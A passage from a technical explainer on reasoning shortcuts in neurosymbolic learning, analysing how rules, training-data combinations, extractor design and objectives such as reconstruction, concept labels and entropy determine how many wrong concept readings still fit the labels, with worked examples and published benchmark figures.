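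Adding a single sum to the training data can remove all 35 shortcuts, but only some sums do so. If the training set also contained 0 + 1 = 1, both chains would be fixed, because the table allows 0 and 1 only to move up and their sum stays at 1 only if neither moves. If the extra sum were 0 + 5 = 5 instead, 0 could still go up by the same amount as 5 goes down, leaving six readings, including the complete exchange. Of the 25 possible pairs with one even and one odd digit, 12 would remove every shortcut and 13 would leave six readings.

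Knowing one digit in each chain is also enough, because it fixes the offset. Marconato and colleagues therefore supplied labels for only 4 and 9 in some of their experiments. In *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026) later used one labelled image for each of the ten digits and report 96 per cent digit accuracy on MNIST-EvenOdd, compared with 27 per cent for a baseline without these images.

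### An experiment that adds sums step by step

Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, tested what happens as the training data include more concept combinations. They used MNIST-Half, which contains only the digits 0 to 4 and, in its original form, only the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. The sum 0 + 0 determines the value assigned to images of 0, and 0 + 1 then determines the value for 1. The other two sums leave three possible ways to assign values to images of 2, 3 and 4 if the model can output only 0 to 4, and six if it can output all ten digits. Adding 0 + 2 determines the value for 2, and therefore those for 3 and 4.

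Takemura and Inoue trained each system on 10,000 examples for five epochs and averaged the digit accuracy over ten runs. The table shows five of the systems. NeurASP connects a neural network to a solver for logic programs. One version of NeurASP used a list of written-out digit pairs, and the other used the arithmetic rule. MatLP is Takemura and Inoue's method, which represents the rules as a matrix.

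| Sums in the training data | Readings left | NeurASP, written-out pairs | NeurASP, arithmetic rule | MatLP | Logic Tensor Networks | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four | 3 | 41.1% | 41.0% | 41.1% | 19.1% | 0.2% |
| also 0 + 2 | 1 | 97.4% | 41.1% | 68.3% | 19.1% | 0.2% |
| also 0 + 2 and 0 + 3 | 1 | 91.7% | 91.5% | 80.1% | 19.1% | 0.2% |
| also 0 + 2 and 0 + 4 | 1 | 99.4% | 99.4% | 81.8% | 19.1% | 0.2% |
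| also 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 | 1 | 99.3% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 19.1% | 0.2% |

The three results of about 41 per cent in the first row closely match the prediction from the count. Both wrong readings get 0 and 1 right and misread 2, 3 and 4, and zeros and ones make up 41.2 per cent of the images of these five digits in the standard MNIST test set. A run that had learned the correct reading would have scored close to 100 per cent and raised the average noticeably, so probably none of the ten runs learned it.

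Training can fail even when the concept combinations in the data rule out every shortcut. From the second row on, only the correct reading fits the data, yet NeurASP with the arithmetic rule stayed at 41.1 per cent until the data also included 0 + 3 or 0 + 4. These sums rule out no further readings after 0 + 2, but they give the network more examples in which it has to read a 2, 3 or 4 correctly, and this evidently made the correct reading easier to find.

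The scores of Logic Tensor Networks and DeepProbLog need another explanation. A network that reads each digit separately and gets all four original sums right must read 0 and 1 correctly, so it scores at least about 41 per cent. Both systems scored lower, so they had not solved the addition task, and their errors are not reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense. Logic Tensor Networks scored 19.1 per cent, which equals the share of zeros in the test images and suggests that the network read only the zeros correctly. DeepProbLog scored 0.2 per cent, which is far below guessing and can't be explained by counting the possible readings.

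The design also makes it hard to credit the data alone, because Takemura and Inoue added a rule with each new sum. In the example they give, the rule for the label 5 requires the first image to be a 2 and the second a 3, which is almost the same as labelling the digits. This may be why NeurASP did so much better with written-out pairs in the second row, although it had no such advantage in the first.

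### Why frequency does not matter at the optimum

In all these counts a sum either occurs or does not. The reason lies in the form of the label likelihood. Let P(g) be the frequency of the ground-truth concept vector g in the training distribution and p(β(g) | g) the probability that the model gives to the correct label when g is true. For a model that treats all images of g alike, the average log-likelihood is

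Σ P(g) · ln p(β(g) | g), summed over all g in the support.

The sum reaches its maximum of zero only if the model gives the correct label probability 1 for every g in the support. This holds for any positive weights P(g), so the formula Marconato and colleagues use to count the optimal deterministic remappings includes the support but not the frequencies.

Reducing the share of 5 + 5 in the training distribution from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent doesn't change the set of optimal readings, but removing the combination entirely makes five shortcuts optimal. Knowledge complexity can change with the frequencies even when no shortcut appears or disappears.

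### Rare combinations in a finite training set

The argument assumes that the model is trained on the whole distribution and reaches the exact optimum. A real training set is a sample, so a combination with a frequency of 0.001 may be missing from it. The probability that it is missing from 1,000 independently drawn examples is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or 0.37. With about 3,000 examples, the probability falls to 0.05. These figures measure only whether the combination appears at all, not how many examples guarantee that the concepts are learned well.

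Suppose that 5 + 5 is the rare combination in the earlier example and the other three sums make up the rest of the data. A model that reads 5 as 6, 4 as 3, 3 as 2 and 2 as 3 fails only on 5 + 5, predicting 12. Its label accuracy is 99.9 per cent, but its digit accuracy is zero. A test set of 1,000 examples from the same source would miss the error with the same probability of 0.37. If the test set did contain one 5 + 5, the wrong label could easily be blamed on a badly written digit.

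Even when the rare combination is in the training set, it has little effect on the average loss. Suppose the model gives the correct label for 5 + 5 a probability of only 0.01. The loss for that example is 4.6, but if 5 + 5 makes up one in 1,000 training examples, it adds only 0.0046 to the average. The intended reading still has a lower average loss, but the difference is so small that training may stop before it affects what the model learns.

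Checking which concept combinations occur in a real dataset is harder than in these examples, because the concepts are usually unlabelled. If a combination is absent from a random sample of n annotated examples, its frequency in the data could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95 per cent confidence). For example, if none of 300 randomly sampled road scenes shows a pedestrian at a green light, scenes that do could still make up about one per cent of the data. It usually takes less work to identify the combinations that would expose a shortcut, then search for them or record them deliberately.

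### When the rule itself makes some concepts rare

A dataset can contain every concept equally often and still have very few examples that determine how a model should interpret one of them. *On Characterizing and Mitigating Imbalances in Multi-Instance Partial Label Learning* (Wang, Tsamoura and Roth, 2024) studies this with groups of digit images labelled only with the largest digit in the group. With two images and uniformly distributed digits, the label 0 has a probability of 1 per cent, because both digits must be 0, while the label 9 has a probability of 19 per cent.

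A reader that takes every 0 for a 1 gets only 1 per cent of the labels wrong, because the maximum changes only when both digits are 0. A reader that takes every 9 for an 8 gets 19 per cent wrong. Wang and colleagues derived a general upper bound on the error rate for each class, given the rate of wrong labels under the rule. With uniform digits, this bound rises fastest for 0 and slowest for 9, and 0 was the hardest digit to learn in their experiment. If the labels are uniform instead, the bound makes 0 the easiest digit. Uniform labels require 32 per cent of all digits to be zeros and only 5 per cent to be nines.

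They then trained networks on 3,000 groups of three, four or five images. The baseline used Semantic Loss. Their own method first estimates how common each digit is, using only the labels. For each batch, it then chooses digit values that fit the labels, stay close to the network's own predictions and roughly match the estimated frequencies, and trains the network on those values. The table gives the average accuracy and standard deviation over three runs with uniformly distributed digits. It also shows how often, by calculation, a training set of this size would lack the label 0.

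| Images per group | Probability of the label 0 | Chance that 3,000 groups lack it | Semantic Loss | With estimated frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.001 | 5% | 84.2% ± 11.9 | 96.1% ± 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 74% | 73.8% ± 2.4 | 78.3% ± 4.8 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 97% | 59.9% ± 5.6 | 59.9% ± 6.6 |

The frequencies helped a lot with three images per group and not at all with five. A plausible reason is that with five images the training set contains little information about the small digits. On average, only 31 of the 3,000 groups have a label of 3 or less. A network that recognised only the digits from 4 to 9 would reach about 60 per cent accuracy, close to the measured figure, but the published averages do not show which digits the networks got wrong.

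The decline may have causes other than rarity. Larger groups also have larger compatible sets. With five images, for example, 40,951 of the 100,000 digit combinations have the label 9. To save computing time, Wang and colleagues trained on only some of the compatible combinations, which may also have lowered accuracy. In addition, they did only three runs, which is few when the standard deviation can reach 12 points.

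In a second task, the network trained on pairs of photographs from ten classes, each pair labelled only with the closest category the two photographs shared. When the classes were mildly imbalanced, the method raised average accuracy from 67.9 to 81.3 per cent. RECORDS, an existing method for imbalanced data in which each label describes a single object, lowered it to 48.2 per cent. Standard remedies for class imbalance may therefore reduce accuracy when a label depends on several objects.

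### Frequency cannot break an exact symmetry by itself

Some shortcuts give the correct label for every possible combination, so no addition to the data can exclude them. Take two bits and the rule XOR. A per-object reader that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 always gets the label right, since two bits differ exactly when their opposites differ. (With three bits, the flip would turn an even number of ones into an odd one and the labels would be wrong.)

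The label likelihood cannot distinguish the flipped reading from the correct one, even when 0s and 1s are unequally frequent. If 70 per cent of the bits are 1, the flipped reader outputs 1 only 30 per cent of the time, but the likelihood depends only on whether the label is right, and both readers get every label right. The share of pairs with different bits is also the same for both, 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42 per cent.

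Estimating the frequencies from the labels, as Wang and colleagues do, does not recover the missing information either. If 42 per cent of the pairs differ, the share of ones could be 70 or 30 per cent, since both solve 2p(1 − p) = 0.42. A developer needs another source to know that ones are more common, and can then detect the flip by counting how often the trained reader outputs 1. If both bits are equally common, this check cannot detect the flip.

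Larger tasks can have the same problem. If the label is only the last digit of the sum, a reader that swaps 0 with 5, 1 with 6 and so on still gets the label right for all 100 pairs, because the two shifts of five add up to ten and leave the last digit unchanged. Takemura and Inoue trained several systems on sums labelled only with the remainder after division by k, for k from 2 to 10. All of them did badly for k from 2 to 5, even with 25,600 examples. A per-object reader trained on every pair still has 1,024 optimal readings for k = 5 and more than 19 million for k = 2.

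### The rank condition

Tao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Deciphering Raw Data in Neuro-Symbolic Learning with Provable Guarantees*, asked when known frequencies are enough to recover the concepts. They worked with abductive learning, in which a classifier reads each object separately, a reasoning step replaces readings that contradict the rules, and the classifier trains on the corrected values. They observed that an object's position in its sequence gives a clue about its class.

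In their first example, each sequence of three images forms a correct equation, x AND y = z. The four possible equations are 0 AND 0 = 0, 0 AND 1 = 0, 1 AND 0 = 0 and 1 AND 1 = 1. If all four are equally common, they contain seven zeros and five ones, distributed as follows.

| True value | First position | Second position | Third position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/7 | 2/7 | 3/7 |
| 1 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 |

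A group of similar-looking images must be zeros if three in seven of them appear in the third position, and ones if one in five do. These frequencies distinguish the two classes because their rows in the matrix differ. With more than two classes, different rows aren't enough, because a mixture of some classes might still match another class's row. In general, the matrix must have full rank, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others. If the task has several labels, the matrix has a column for each combination of position and label.

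In the two-bit XOR task, whether the condition holds depends on how often each bit value occurs. If 70 per cent of the bits are 1, a 1 is paired with a 0 in 30 per cent of cases and a 0 is paired with a 1 in 70 per cent, so the rows differ and the matrix has full rank. If 0 and 1 are equally common, both figures are 50 per cent, so the rows are identical and the condition fails. When digits are uniformly distributed, ordinary addition meets the condition, but predicting only the last digit of the sum does not, because every digit occurs with every label equally often.

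Filling in the matrix requires knowing either how common each class is or that all permitted sequences are equally common. The method also assumes that, within each class, an object's appearance doesn't depend on its position. This assumption would fail if the two positions were photographed with different cameras.

Tao and colleagues prove that if the matrix has full rank, a classifier that minimises a particular loss recovers the true classes. This loss measures how well the classifier's readings predict the position and label of each object. They also prove that it is at most the usual training loss plus a constant, provided that the reasoning step picks its corrections at random from the permitted ones. They say this is roughly what happens early in training, before the classifier has learned anything. They conclude that many knowledge bases satisfy the rank condition and should allow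 successful learning.

But a low upper limit does not mean that the loss it bounds has reached its minimum. The flipped reader for XOR has a perfect label likelihood at any frequency, including 70 per cent, where the matrix has full rank. The AND example has an even simpler shortcut, which is to read every image as 0. This always produces the equation 0 AND 0 = 0, which is correct, so the reasoning step finds nothing to change. Reading every image as 1 also works. A task that passes the rank test can therefore still have shortcuts if the objective rewards only agreement with the rules.

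A second example from Tao and colleagues does exclude both of these classifiers. It shows only the two inputs of AND and uses the result as the label. Both results occur in the data, so reading everything as 0 gives the wrong label for 1 AND 1, and reading everything as 1 gives the wrong label for the other three combinations.

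## Work out what the training objective rewards

Several readings may still fit the labels after the knowledge and the data have been checked, and an objective that measures only the fit to the labels scores them all equally. Checking whether the objective is a cause of the shortcuts in a task means writing it out and looking for a term that depends on the concepts other than through the label.

### How the label likelihood scores concepts

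For an image x with the label y, the sum that a probabilistic inference layer calculates is

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x), summed over every c compatible with y.

Training maximises the average of ln p(y | x) over the training examples, which is at most zero.

The label "stop" on an image of a lone pedestrian is compatible with the true vector, (0, 1), but also with (1, 0), a red light alone. The table shows how three extractors might divide their probability between these two vectors.

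| Probability of (1, 0) | Probability of (0, 1) | Probability of "stop" | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The two extractors have the same score, even though the first is almost certain of the wrong answer and the second is almost certain of the right one. The score falls only when an extractor assigns probability outside the compatible set. For example, if the second extractor gave its remaining 0.1 to a clear road instead of a red light, the probability of "stop" would be 0.9 and its logarithm would be −0.11.

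In the overview, Marconato and colleagues give the general condition: a NeSy predictor reaches the maximum likelihood if and only if its label distribution matches the true one for every input that occurs. The concepts do not appear in this condition. It follows from a standard way of splitting up the expected log-likelihood, which Marconato and colleagues used in their 2023 analysis:

expected ln p(y | x) = −H − KL.

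H is the entropy of the true labels, which measures how uncertain they are when the input is known. It is the same for every model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the predicted label distribution is from the true one, and it is zero only if the two agree. If each image has exactly one correct label, as in all the examples so far, H is zero, and the model has to give that label probability 1 to make KL zero.

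Uncertain labels can make further readings optimal. If drivers stop for an amber light 70 per cent of the time and the rules include this figure, an extractor could read every amber light as a red light with probability 0.7 and as a clear road with probability 0.3. It would match the true labels without using the amber concept. Always reading amber as red would not match them, and neither would always reading it as a clear road, so a count of deterministic shortcuts would miss this one. Marconato and colleagues prove that such optima can exist, and that in some tasks they may be the only ones.

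### Four designs and their objectives

Research on shortcuts has concentrated on four designs of NeSy predictor, which differ in how they use the rules during training.

DeepProbLog and other probabilistic logic layers use the sum above both to train the model and to predict labels. A label that contradicts the rules gets a probability of zero.

The Semantic Loss is the negative logarithm of the same sum. Training adds it, multiplied by a weight, to an ordinary classification loss, while a separate neural layer predicts the label. If both parts of the total can reach zero, the weight does not affect which readings are optimal. The rules are not used after training, so the neural layer can predict the right label even from concepts that contradict it. Correct label predictions are therefore weaker evidence of a reasoning shortcut in this design, and one should also check that the Semantic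 Loss is close to zero.

Logic Tensor Networks give statements degrees of truth between 0 and 1 and, by default, compute the degree of "a or b" as a + b − ab. Training maximises the average degree to which the predicted concepts and the correct label satisfy the rules. To predict a label, the model takes the most probable concept vector and picks the label that best satisfies the rules. Rewording a rule can change its degree of truth even when the meaning stays the same. For example, if "red light" has the degree 0.5, "red light or red light" has the degree 0.75.

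Abductive Learning replaces the extractor's most probable vector with the nearest vector compatible with the correct label, then trains the extractor on that replacement. If the most probable vector is already compatible, it stays unchanged, and training only makes the extractor more confident in it.

The next table gives the loss of each design for the lone pedestrian. The Semantic Loss column covers only the part of the loss that uses the rules.

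| Reading of a lone pedestrian | Probabilistic logic layer | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks | Abductive Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) for certain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) for certain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 on (1, 0), 0.1 on (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 on (1, 0), 0.9 on (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 on each | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

Logic Tensor Networks and Abductive Learning have a higher loss when the extractor is undecided. But swapping the two vectors doesn't change the loss in any design, so confidence in the red light gives the same loss as confidence in the pedestrian.

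### Why all four share the deterministic shortcuts

A deterministic shortcut puts all the probability on one compatible vector for each image. The sum in a probabilistic logic layer is then 1, and the Semantic Loss is −ln 1 = 0. The truth degrees in a Logic Tensor Network are all 0 or 1, and fuzzy logic gives the same results as ordinary logic for those values, so the rules are fully satisfied. In Abductive Learning, the predicted vector is itself the nearest compatible one, and the extractor already gives it probability 1.

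In 2023, Marconato and colleagues proved this for DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks. The overview extends the result to any inference layer that derives the correct label from each single concept vector. Switching between these designs can therefore change which shortcut a model learns, but every deterministic shortcut remains an optimal solution.

For Abductive Learning, the argument assumes that the predicted vector is nearer to itself than to any other vector. According to the overview, Yang and colleagues showed that the risk of a shortcut falls if the distance is always zero. All compatible vectors are then equally near, and if the algorithm picks among them at random, the extractor does best by spreading its probability evenly over them. For "stop", which has three compatible vectors under the two-concept rule, the true vector gets a probability of one third,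 so the concept risk is ln 3, or about 1.1, instead of infinity. However, the correct reading, which gives the true vector a probability of 1, is then no longer optimal either.

### When mixed shortcuts differ

A mixed shortcut divides probability between several readings. In a probabilistic logic layer, any average of optimal extractors is also optimal. If two extractors each give the correct label a probability of 1, their average with weights λ and 1 − λ gives it a probability of λ + (1 − λ) = 1.

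Logic Tensor Networks do not have this property in general. Marconato and colleagues show this with the rule "C1 or C2". If the extractor gives (1, 0) probability λ and (0, 1) probability 1 − λ, the concepts have degrees λ and 1 − λ, and the rule has degree 1 − λ + λ². This is below 1 unless λ is 0 or 1, and an even split gives 0.75.

The contrast is smaller in practice than the table suggests, because DeepProbLog and the Semantic Loss normally predict each concept independently. Such an extractor cannot represent an even split between (1, 0) and (0, 1). If it gives each concept a probability of 0.5, it also gives 0.25 to (0, 0), a clear road, and 0.25 to (1, 1), a red light and a pedestrian. The probability of "stop" is then 0.75, as in Logic Tensor Networks. Other mixtures remain optimal in all three designs. For example, an extractor may give the red light a probability of 1 and the pedestrian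 a probability between 0 and 1. This divides the probability between (1, 0) and (1, 1), which both lead to "stop".

Mixing can also happen across images. An extractor might confidently read half of all lone pedestrians as red lights and the other half correctly, perhaps depending on their clothing. The concept remapping is then an even split because it averages over images, but the reading of each image is certain and compatible. All four designs give such an extractor a loss of zero.

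Penalising confidence does not eliminate reasoning shortcuts. Concept smoothing prevents the extractor from giving all the probability to one vector, which rules out every deterministic shortcut. But according to the overview, it still allows mixtures of compatible vectors. It also rules out the intended reading, which is itself deterministic.

### Extremality

Counting deterministic shortcuts would be of limited use if mixed ones could exist without them. The overview therefore includes a condition called extremality, which Bortolotti and colleagues introduced in 2025. Take two concept vectors c and c′ that lead to different labels, and let an extractor give them the probabilities λ and 1 − λ. An inference layer β satisfies extremality if, for every λ strictly between 0 and 1,

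max β(λc + (1 − λ)c′) < max(max β(c), max β(c′)),

where max β stands for the probability of the most probable label. If every concept vector determines its label, the right-hand side is 1. The condition then means that a mixture of vectors with different labels never makes any label certain.

Probabilistic addition satisfies the condition. If an extractor gives the pair (0, 1) a probability of 0.6 and (0, 2) a probability of 0.4, the most probable sum is 1, but its probability is only 0.6. An inference layer that first rounded to the most probable pair would violate the condition, because it would predict the sum 1 with certainty. An extractor could then assign 40 per cent of its probability to a pair with the wrong sum and still reach the maximum likelihood.

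A theorem by Bortolotti and colleagues, which Marconato and colleagues restate, applies when each input has one true concept vector and each concept vector has one label. Under these assumptions, if the inference layer satisfies extremality and the task has no deterministic shortcuts, every predictor that reaches the maximum likelihood has learned the correct concepts for the inputs in the training distribution.

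The reason is easiest to see for an unrestricted extractor. Because of extremality, an optimal extractor gives no probability to vectors with a wrong label. Any mixed shortcut must then consist of compatible vectors, at least one of which is wrong. An extractor that always output this wrong vector would be a deterministic shortcut, which contradicts the assumption that there are none.

The guarantee applies only when there are no deterministic shortcuts. Extremality does not constrain a mixture of a red light and a pedestrian, because both lead to the same label. According to the overview, extremality holds for probabilistic logic layers, the Semantic Loss, and Logic Tensor Networks whose fuzzy operators are standard t-norms and t-conorms.

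### What changes when the objective measures more than labels

Adding a term to the objective while keeping the rules, training combinations and network the same directly tests whether the objective is a cause. If some readings are no longer optimal, the original objective was responsible for allowing them.

When a per-object reader trains only on the sums in the addition example (4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5), 60 readings are optimal. The table shows how many remain optimal with other objectives.

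| What the objective measures | Optimal readings |
|---|---|
| Sums | 60 |
| Sums and reconstruction of each digit | 36 |
| Sums and the concept label of 4 | 6 |
| Sums, reconstruction of each digit and the concept label of 4 | 2 |
| Sums and the concept labels of 4 and 3 | 1 |

### Reconstruction

A reconstruction term requires a second network, the decoder, to reproduce the input from the predicted concepts. The decoder usually also receives variables for style, such as the slant of the handwriting. Suppose the first network labels 4 as 5, 5 as 4, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. The sums 4 + 5 and 2 + 3 are still correct, but 5 and 2 now share the label 4. When the decoder receives a 4, it has no basis for drawing a 5 rather than a 2, so the reconstruction loss cannot reach its minimum.

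If the decoder redraws each digit from its own concept, all four digits must have different values. The digits 3 and 2 can have any of six pairs of values that add up to 5. Each pair rules out four of the ten possible values for the digit 4, two that would give 4 the same value as 3 or 2, and two that would give 5 the same value as 3 or 2. That leaves six values for the digit 4, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 readings, of which 35 are shortcuts. One of them, an example from the overview, reads 3 as 1, 2 as 4, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. The decoder trains together with the reader and has no other source for what the values mean, so it learns to draw a 2 whenever it receives a 4.

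The number 36 holds only for a decoder that works digit by digit. The formal result by Marconato and colleagues requires only that different concept vectors in the support remain different. The pairs (4, 5) and (3, 2) always remain different because their sums differ, so a decoder that draws both digits at once from both concepts could reproduce the images perfectly under all 60 readings. The decoder in the 2023 paper works this way, producing both digits as a single image. The choice of decoder makes a smaller difference in MNIST-EvenOdd. Of the 36 readings that fit its sums, a digit-by-digit decoder leaves two and a decoder for whole pairs leaves four, if every pair occurs in both orders. Both decoders leave the complete exchange, in which every digit is wrong.

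Reconstruction also requires the style variables to carry no information about the concepts. If they recorded whether an image shows a 5 or a 2, the decoder could draw the right digit even though the reader gave both digits the same value.

In a March 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues calculated the effect of reconstruction on extractors that process the whole input together. Without reconstruction, such an extractor can map each concept vector to any vector with the same label, whereas perfect reconstruction lets it use each vector only once. In the driving task, the three scenes that require a stop have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 optimal readings without reconstruction and 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 with it. The extractor can no longer read every such scene as a red light, but it can still swap red lights and pedestrians. For the XOR of three bits, the number of optimal readings falls from 65,536 to 576. If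 two vectors in the data share a label, an unrestricted extractor can always swap them, so reconstruction alone can't make the intended reading the only optimum.

In the addition example, predicting the product as well as the sum still leaves four possible readings, because swapping 4 and 5 changes neither 4 + 5 nor 4 × 5, and the same is true of 2 and 3. The overview incorrectly states that only the intended reading remains. Training the model to also predict whether the first digit is larger than the second would remove the other three. Such labels act as additional knowledge, since Marconato and colleagues prove that training on several tasks together has the same deterministic optima as training on one task that combines all their rules.

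### Concept labels

Concept labels add a term that rewards the extractor for giving the labelled concepts a high probability. Unlike reconstruction, this term depends on which value the extractor predicts, so it can distinguish a reading from one that swaps two of its values. In the addition example, labelling the digit 4 also determines the value of 5, because their sum is known. This leaves six possible readings of 3 and 2. Adding reconstruction leaves only the correct reading and the one that swaps 3 and 2.

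These few labels have a large effect because the per-object reader treats a digit the same way wherever it occurs. An extractor that processes the whole scene can fit the labels and still misread every combination that has none. The driving task has 27 optimal readings. Adding concept labels for scenes with only a red light leaves nine, and adding them for scenes with only a pedestrian as well leaves three. Those three differ in how the extractor reads a pedestrian in front of a red light, because three interpretations of that scene lead to "stop".

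Let S be the number of vectors compatible with a label, ν of which are annotated. The formula by Marconato and colleagues gives that label S^(S − ν) optimal readings with concept labels alone and (S − ν)! when reconstruction is added. The total number of optimal readings is the product over all labels. Reconstruction therefore reduces the number of annotations needed by at most one per label. In the XOR task with three bits, each of the two labels has four compatible vectors, so an unrestricted extractor needs annotations for all eight combinations, or for six with perfect reconstruction. The number of annotations needed grows in proportion to the number of possible combinations, which doubles with every additional yes-or-no concept.

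### Entropy

An entropy term encourages the model to use all concept values about equally often across the data. Marconato and colleagues calculate the average prediction for each concept, measure its entropy on a scale from 0 to 1, and use 1 minus the mean of these entropies as a penalty. A model that never predicts "pedestrian" has an entropy of zero for that concept, so the term penalises this form of concept collapse.

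But entropy depends only on how often each value occurs, so it stays the same if a reader exchanges digits one for one. In the addition example, if both sums are equally common and the entropy term pools all the digits, the term has the same value for all 36 readings that keep the four digits distinct.

The term can even penalise a shortcut less than the correct concepts. Suppose 65 per cent of the driving scenes show a clear road, 30 per cent a lone red light and 5 per cent a lone pedestrian. The correct concepts have entropies of 0.88 for the red light and 0.29 for the pedestrian, which gives a penalty of 0.42. An extractor that detects every real pedestrian but also reports one at every red light predicts "pedestrian" in 35 per cent of the scenes, which raises that concept's entropy to 0.93. All its labels are still correct, and its penalty is only 0.09.

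Uneven frequencies like these occur in real data. BDD-OIA's published concept counts include 5,381 red lights but only 163 people. Marconato and colleagues note that nobody has formally proved that entropy maximisation reduces the number of shortcuts.

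## Count the assignments that knowledge, data and extractor jointly leave

If the objective rewards only correct labels, every remapping of concepts that gets the training labels right is an optimum. The number of such remappings depends on the knowledge, the support of the training data and the extractor. A network that processes a whole image at once can map each combination of concepts differently, whereas one that processes each object separately cannot. A single formula combines these three causes and gives the number of deterministic shortcuts before training.

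### The counting formula

Marconato and colleagues derived the formula in 2023. In the version from their later overview, the number of deterministic shortcuts is

Σ 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the support] − 1, summed over every α in A.

The sum runs over A, the set of deterministic remappings α that the extractor can learn. A remapping adds 1 if the label derived from α(g), the vector the model would predict, is right for every concept vector g in the support, and 0 otherwise. The identity always adds 1, so the formula subtracts 1. The task has deterministic shortcuts if the result is greater than zero.

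The 2023 version counts all optimal remappings, including the identity, so shortcuts exist when the count is greater than one. In the overview, Marconato and colleagues subtract the identity but keep the same threshold, which, taken literally, would miss a task with exactly one shortcut. The totals below include the identity, so a total of 1 means there are no shortcuts.

In the formula, the extractor determines which candidates belong to A, and the knowledge determines β. Every combination in the training data adds a condition inside the brackets, and so does an extra term in the objective, such as reconstruction. Changing one of these may therefore have no effect until another changes too.

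### Four rules on two bits

Two bits have four combinations. An unrestricted extractor can map each combination to any of the four, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 candidates. A per-object reader is defined by how it reads a 0 and how it reads a 1, so it has only four candidates: read both correctly, flip them, read everything as 0 or read everything as 1. The table shows how many candidates pass.

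| Rule | Combinations in the data | Unrestricted extractor | Per-object reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 XOR C2 | all four | 16 | 2 |
| C1 OR C2 | all four | 27 | 1 |
| C1 + C2 | all four | 4 | 1 |
| 2·C1 + C2 | all four | 1 | 1 |
| C1 OR C2 | all except (0, 0) | 108 | 2 |

For an unrestricted extractor and complete data, the number of assignments is the product of the sizes of the compatible sets, one per combination. Under OR, (0, 0) must map to itself, while each of the other three combinations can map to any of the three, which gives 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 assignments. Under XOR, every combination has two options, which gives 16. Under the sum, only (0, 1) and (1, 0) have two options and the other combinations are fixed, which gives 4.

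The per-object reader has only four candidates, so we can try them all. Under XOR, the flip passes, but reading everything as 0 or everything as 1 fails because the two bits would never differ. Under OR, the flip gives the wrong label for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Reading everything as 0 fails on the three positive combinations, and reading everything as 1 fails on (0, 0).

OR leaves more remappings than XOR when the extractor is unrestricted, but fewer when the extractor reads each object separately. A task's ambiguity therefore depends on the extractor as well as the rule.

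In full digit addition, the ten pairs with the sum 9 alone contribute a factor of 10^10 to the number of possible assignments, and the product over all 19 sums is about 5 × 10^78. A per-object reader has 10^10 candidate assignments for the same task, and only the correct one gives the right sum for every pair.

### When new combinations help

In the last row of the table, the data lack (0, 0) and all the remaining labels are 1, so a per-object reader that reads every bit as 1 still predicts every label correctly. Adding (0, 0) to the data excludes this reader. Because a per-object reader treats a 0 the same way everywhere, the new combination also determines how it reads the 0 in (0, 1) and (1, 0).

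For the unrestricted extractor, adding (0, 0) reduces the total by more, from 108 to 27, but the whole reduction comes from (0, 0) itself. Before the addition, (0, 0) could go to any of four vectors and the other three combinations had 27 joint readings, which gives 4 × 27 = 108. Those three combinations still have 27 joint readings afterwards. Each combination contributes its own factor to the product, and new data change only the factor of the combination they add. New combinations can therefore settle how old ones are read only if the extractor shares its readings across combinations.

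In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested how the extractor affects shortcuts on two tasks with complete data, digit addition and the XOR of three bits. For DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks, they trained models until 30 had reached a likelihood of at least 0.95, then counted how many had learned a shortcut. With an unrestricted extractor, all the XOR models had learned one. In digit addition, the share was 96.7 per cent for DeepProbLog, 82.9 per cent for the Semantic Loss and 100 per cent for Logic Tensor Networks. With disentangled extractors, in which each predicted concept depends only on the corresponding true concept, the share fell to zero in every case.

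The zero for three-bit XOR is expected if the same network reads each bit. Three separate networks would also be disentangled, but they would leave four remappings, because flipping any two bits doesn't change whether the number of ones is odd. Anyone claiming that disentanglement removes a task's shortcuts should therefore specify whether the concepts share a network.

Full coverage failed without a shared per-object reader, and such a reader also fails when the data contain too few combinations. On MNIST-EvenOdd, whose 16 pairs leave 36 possible readings, all three designs used disentangled extractors. Their label F1 scores were 85.1 for DeepProbLog, 99.3 for the Semantic Loss and 98.1 for Logic Tensor Networks, but none had a concept F1 above 0.3.

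Using the same extractor for every object is easy if each object comes as a separate image, as in digit addition. A photograph of a road shows lights and pedestrians together, so the model would first have to separate them. Outside arithmetic, the overview lists one benchmark on which researchers had tested disentanglement, the Kandinsky patterns, which are pictures of simple coloured shapes. Disentanglement did not prevent all the shortcuts on that benchmark. The overview lists no such test for BDD-OIA.

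### A driving rule that needs the right scene

Knowledge and data can depend on each other in the same way. Take the rule that the car may go if and only if there is a green light, no red light and no pedestrian. Suppose a detector finds each object in the picture and a per-object reader then names it "green light", "red light", "pedestrian" or "nothing". Each of the three kinds of object can get any of the four names, so there are 4³ = 64 possible readings.

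The training data contain a clear road without lights, each of the three objects alone and a pedestrian at a red light. The lone green light must keep its name, or the car would not go. The red light and the pedestrian can have any name except "green light", so nine readings remain. The table shows how this number changes with a rule that red and green exclude each other, with added data showing a pedestrian at a green light, and with both.

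| Knowledge | Without a pedestrian at a green light | With a pedestrian at a green light |
|---|---|---|
| Driving rule | 9 | 6 |
| Driving rule, red and green exclude each other | 9 | 3 |

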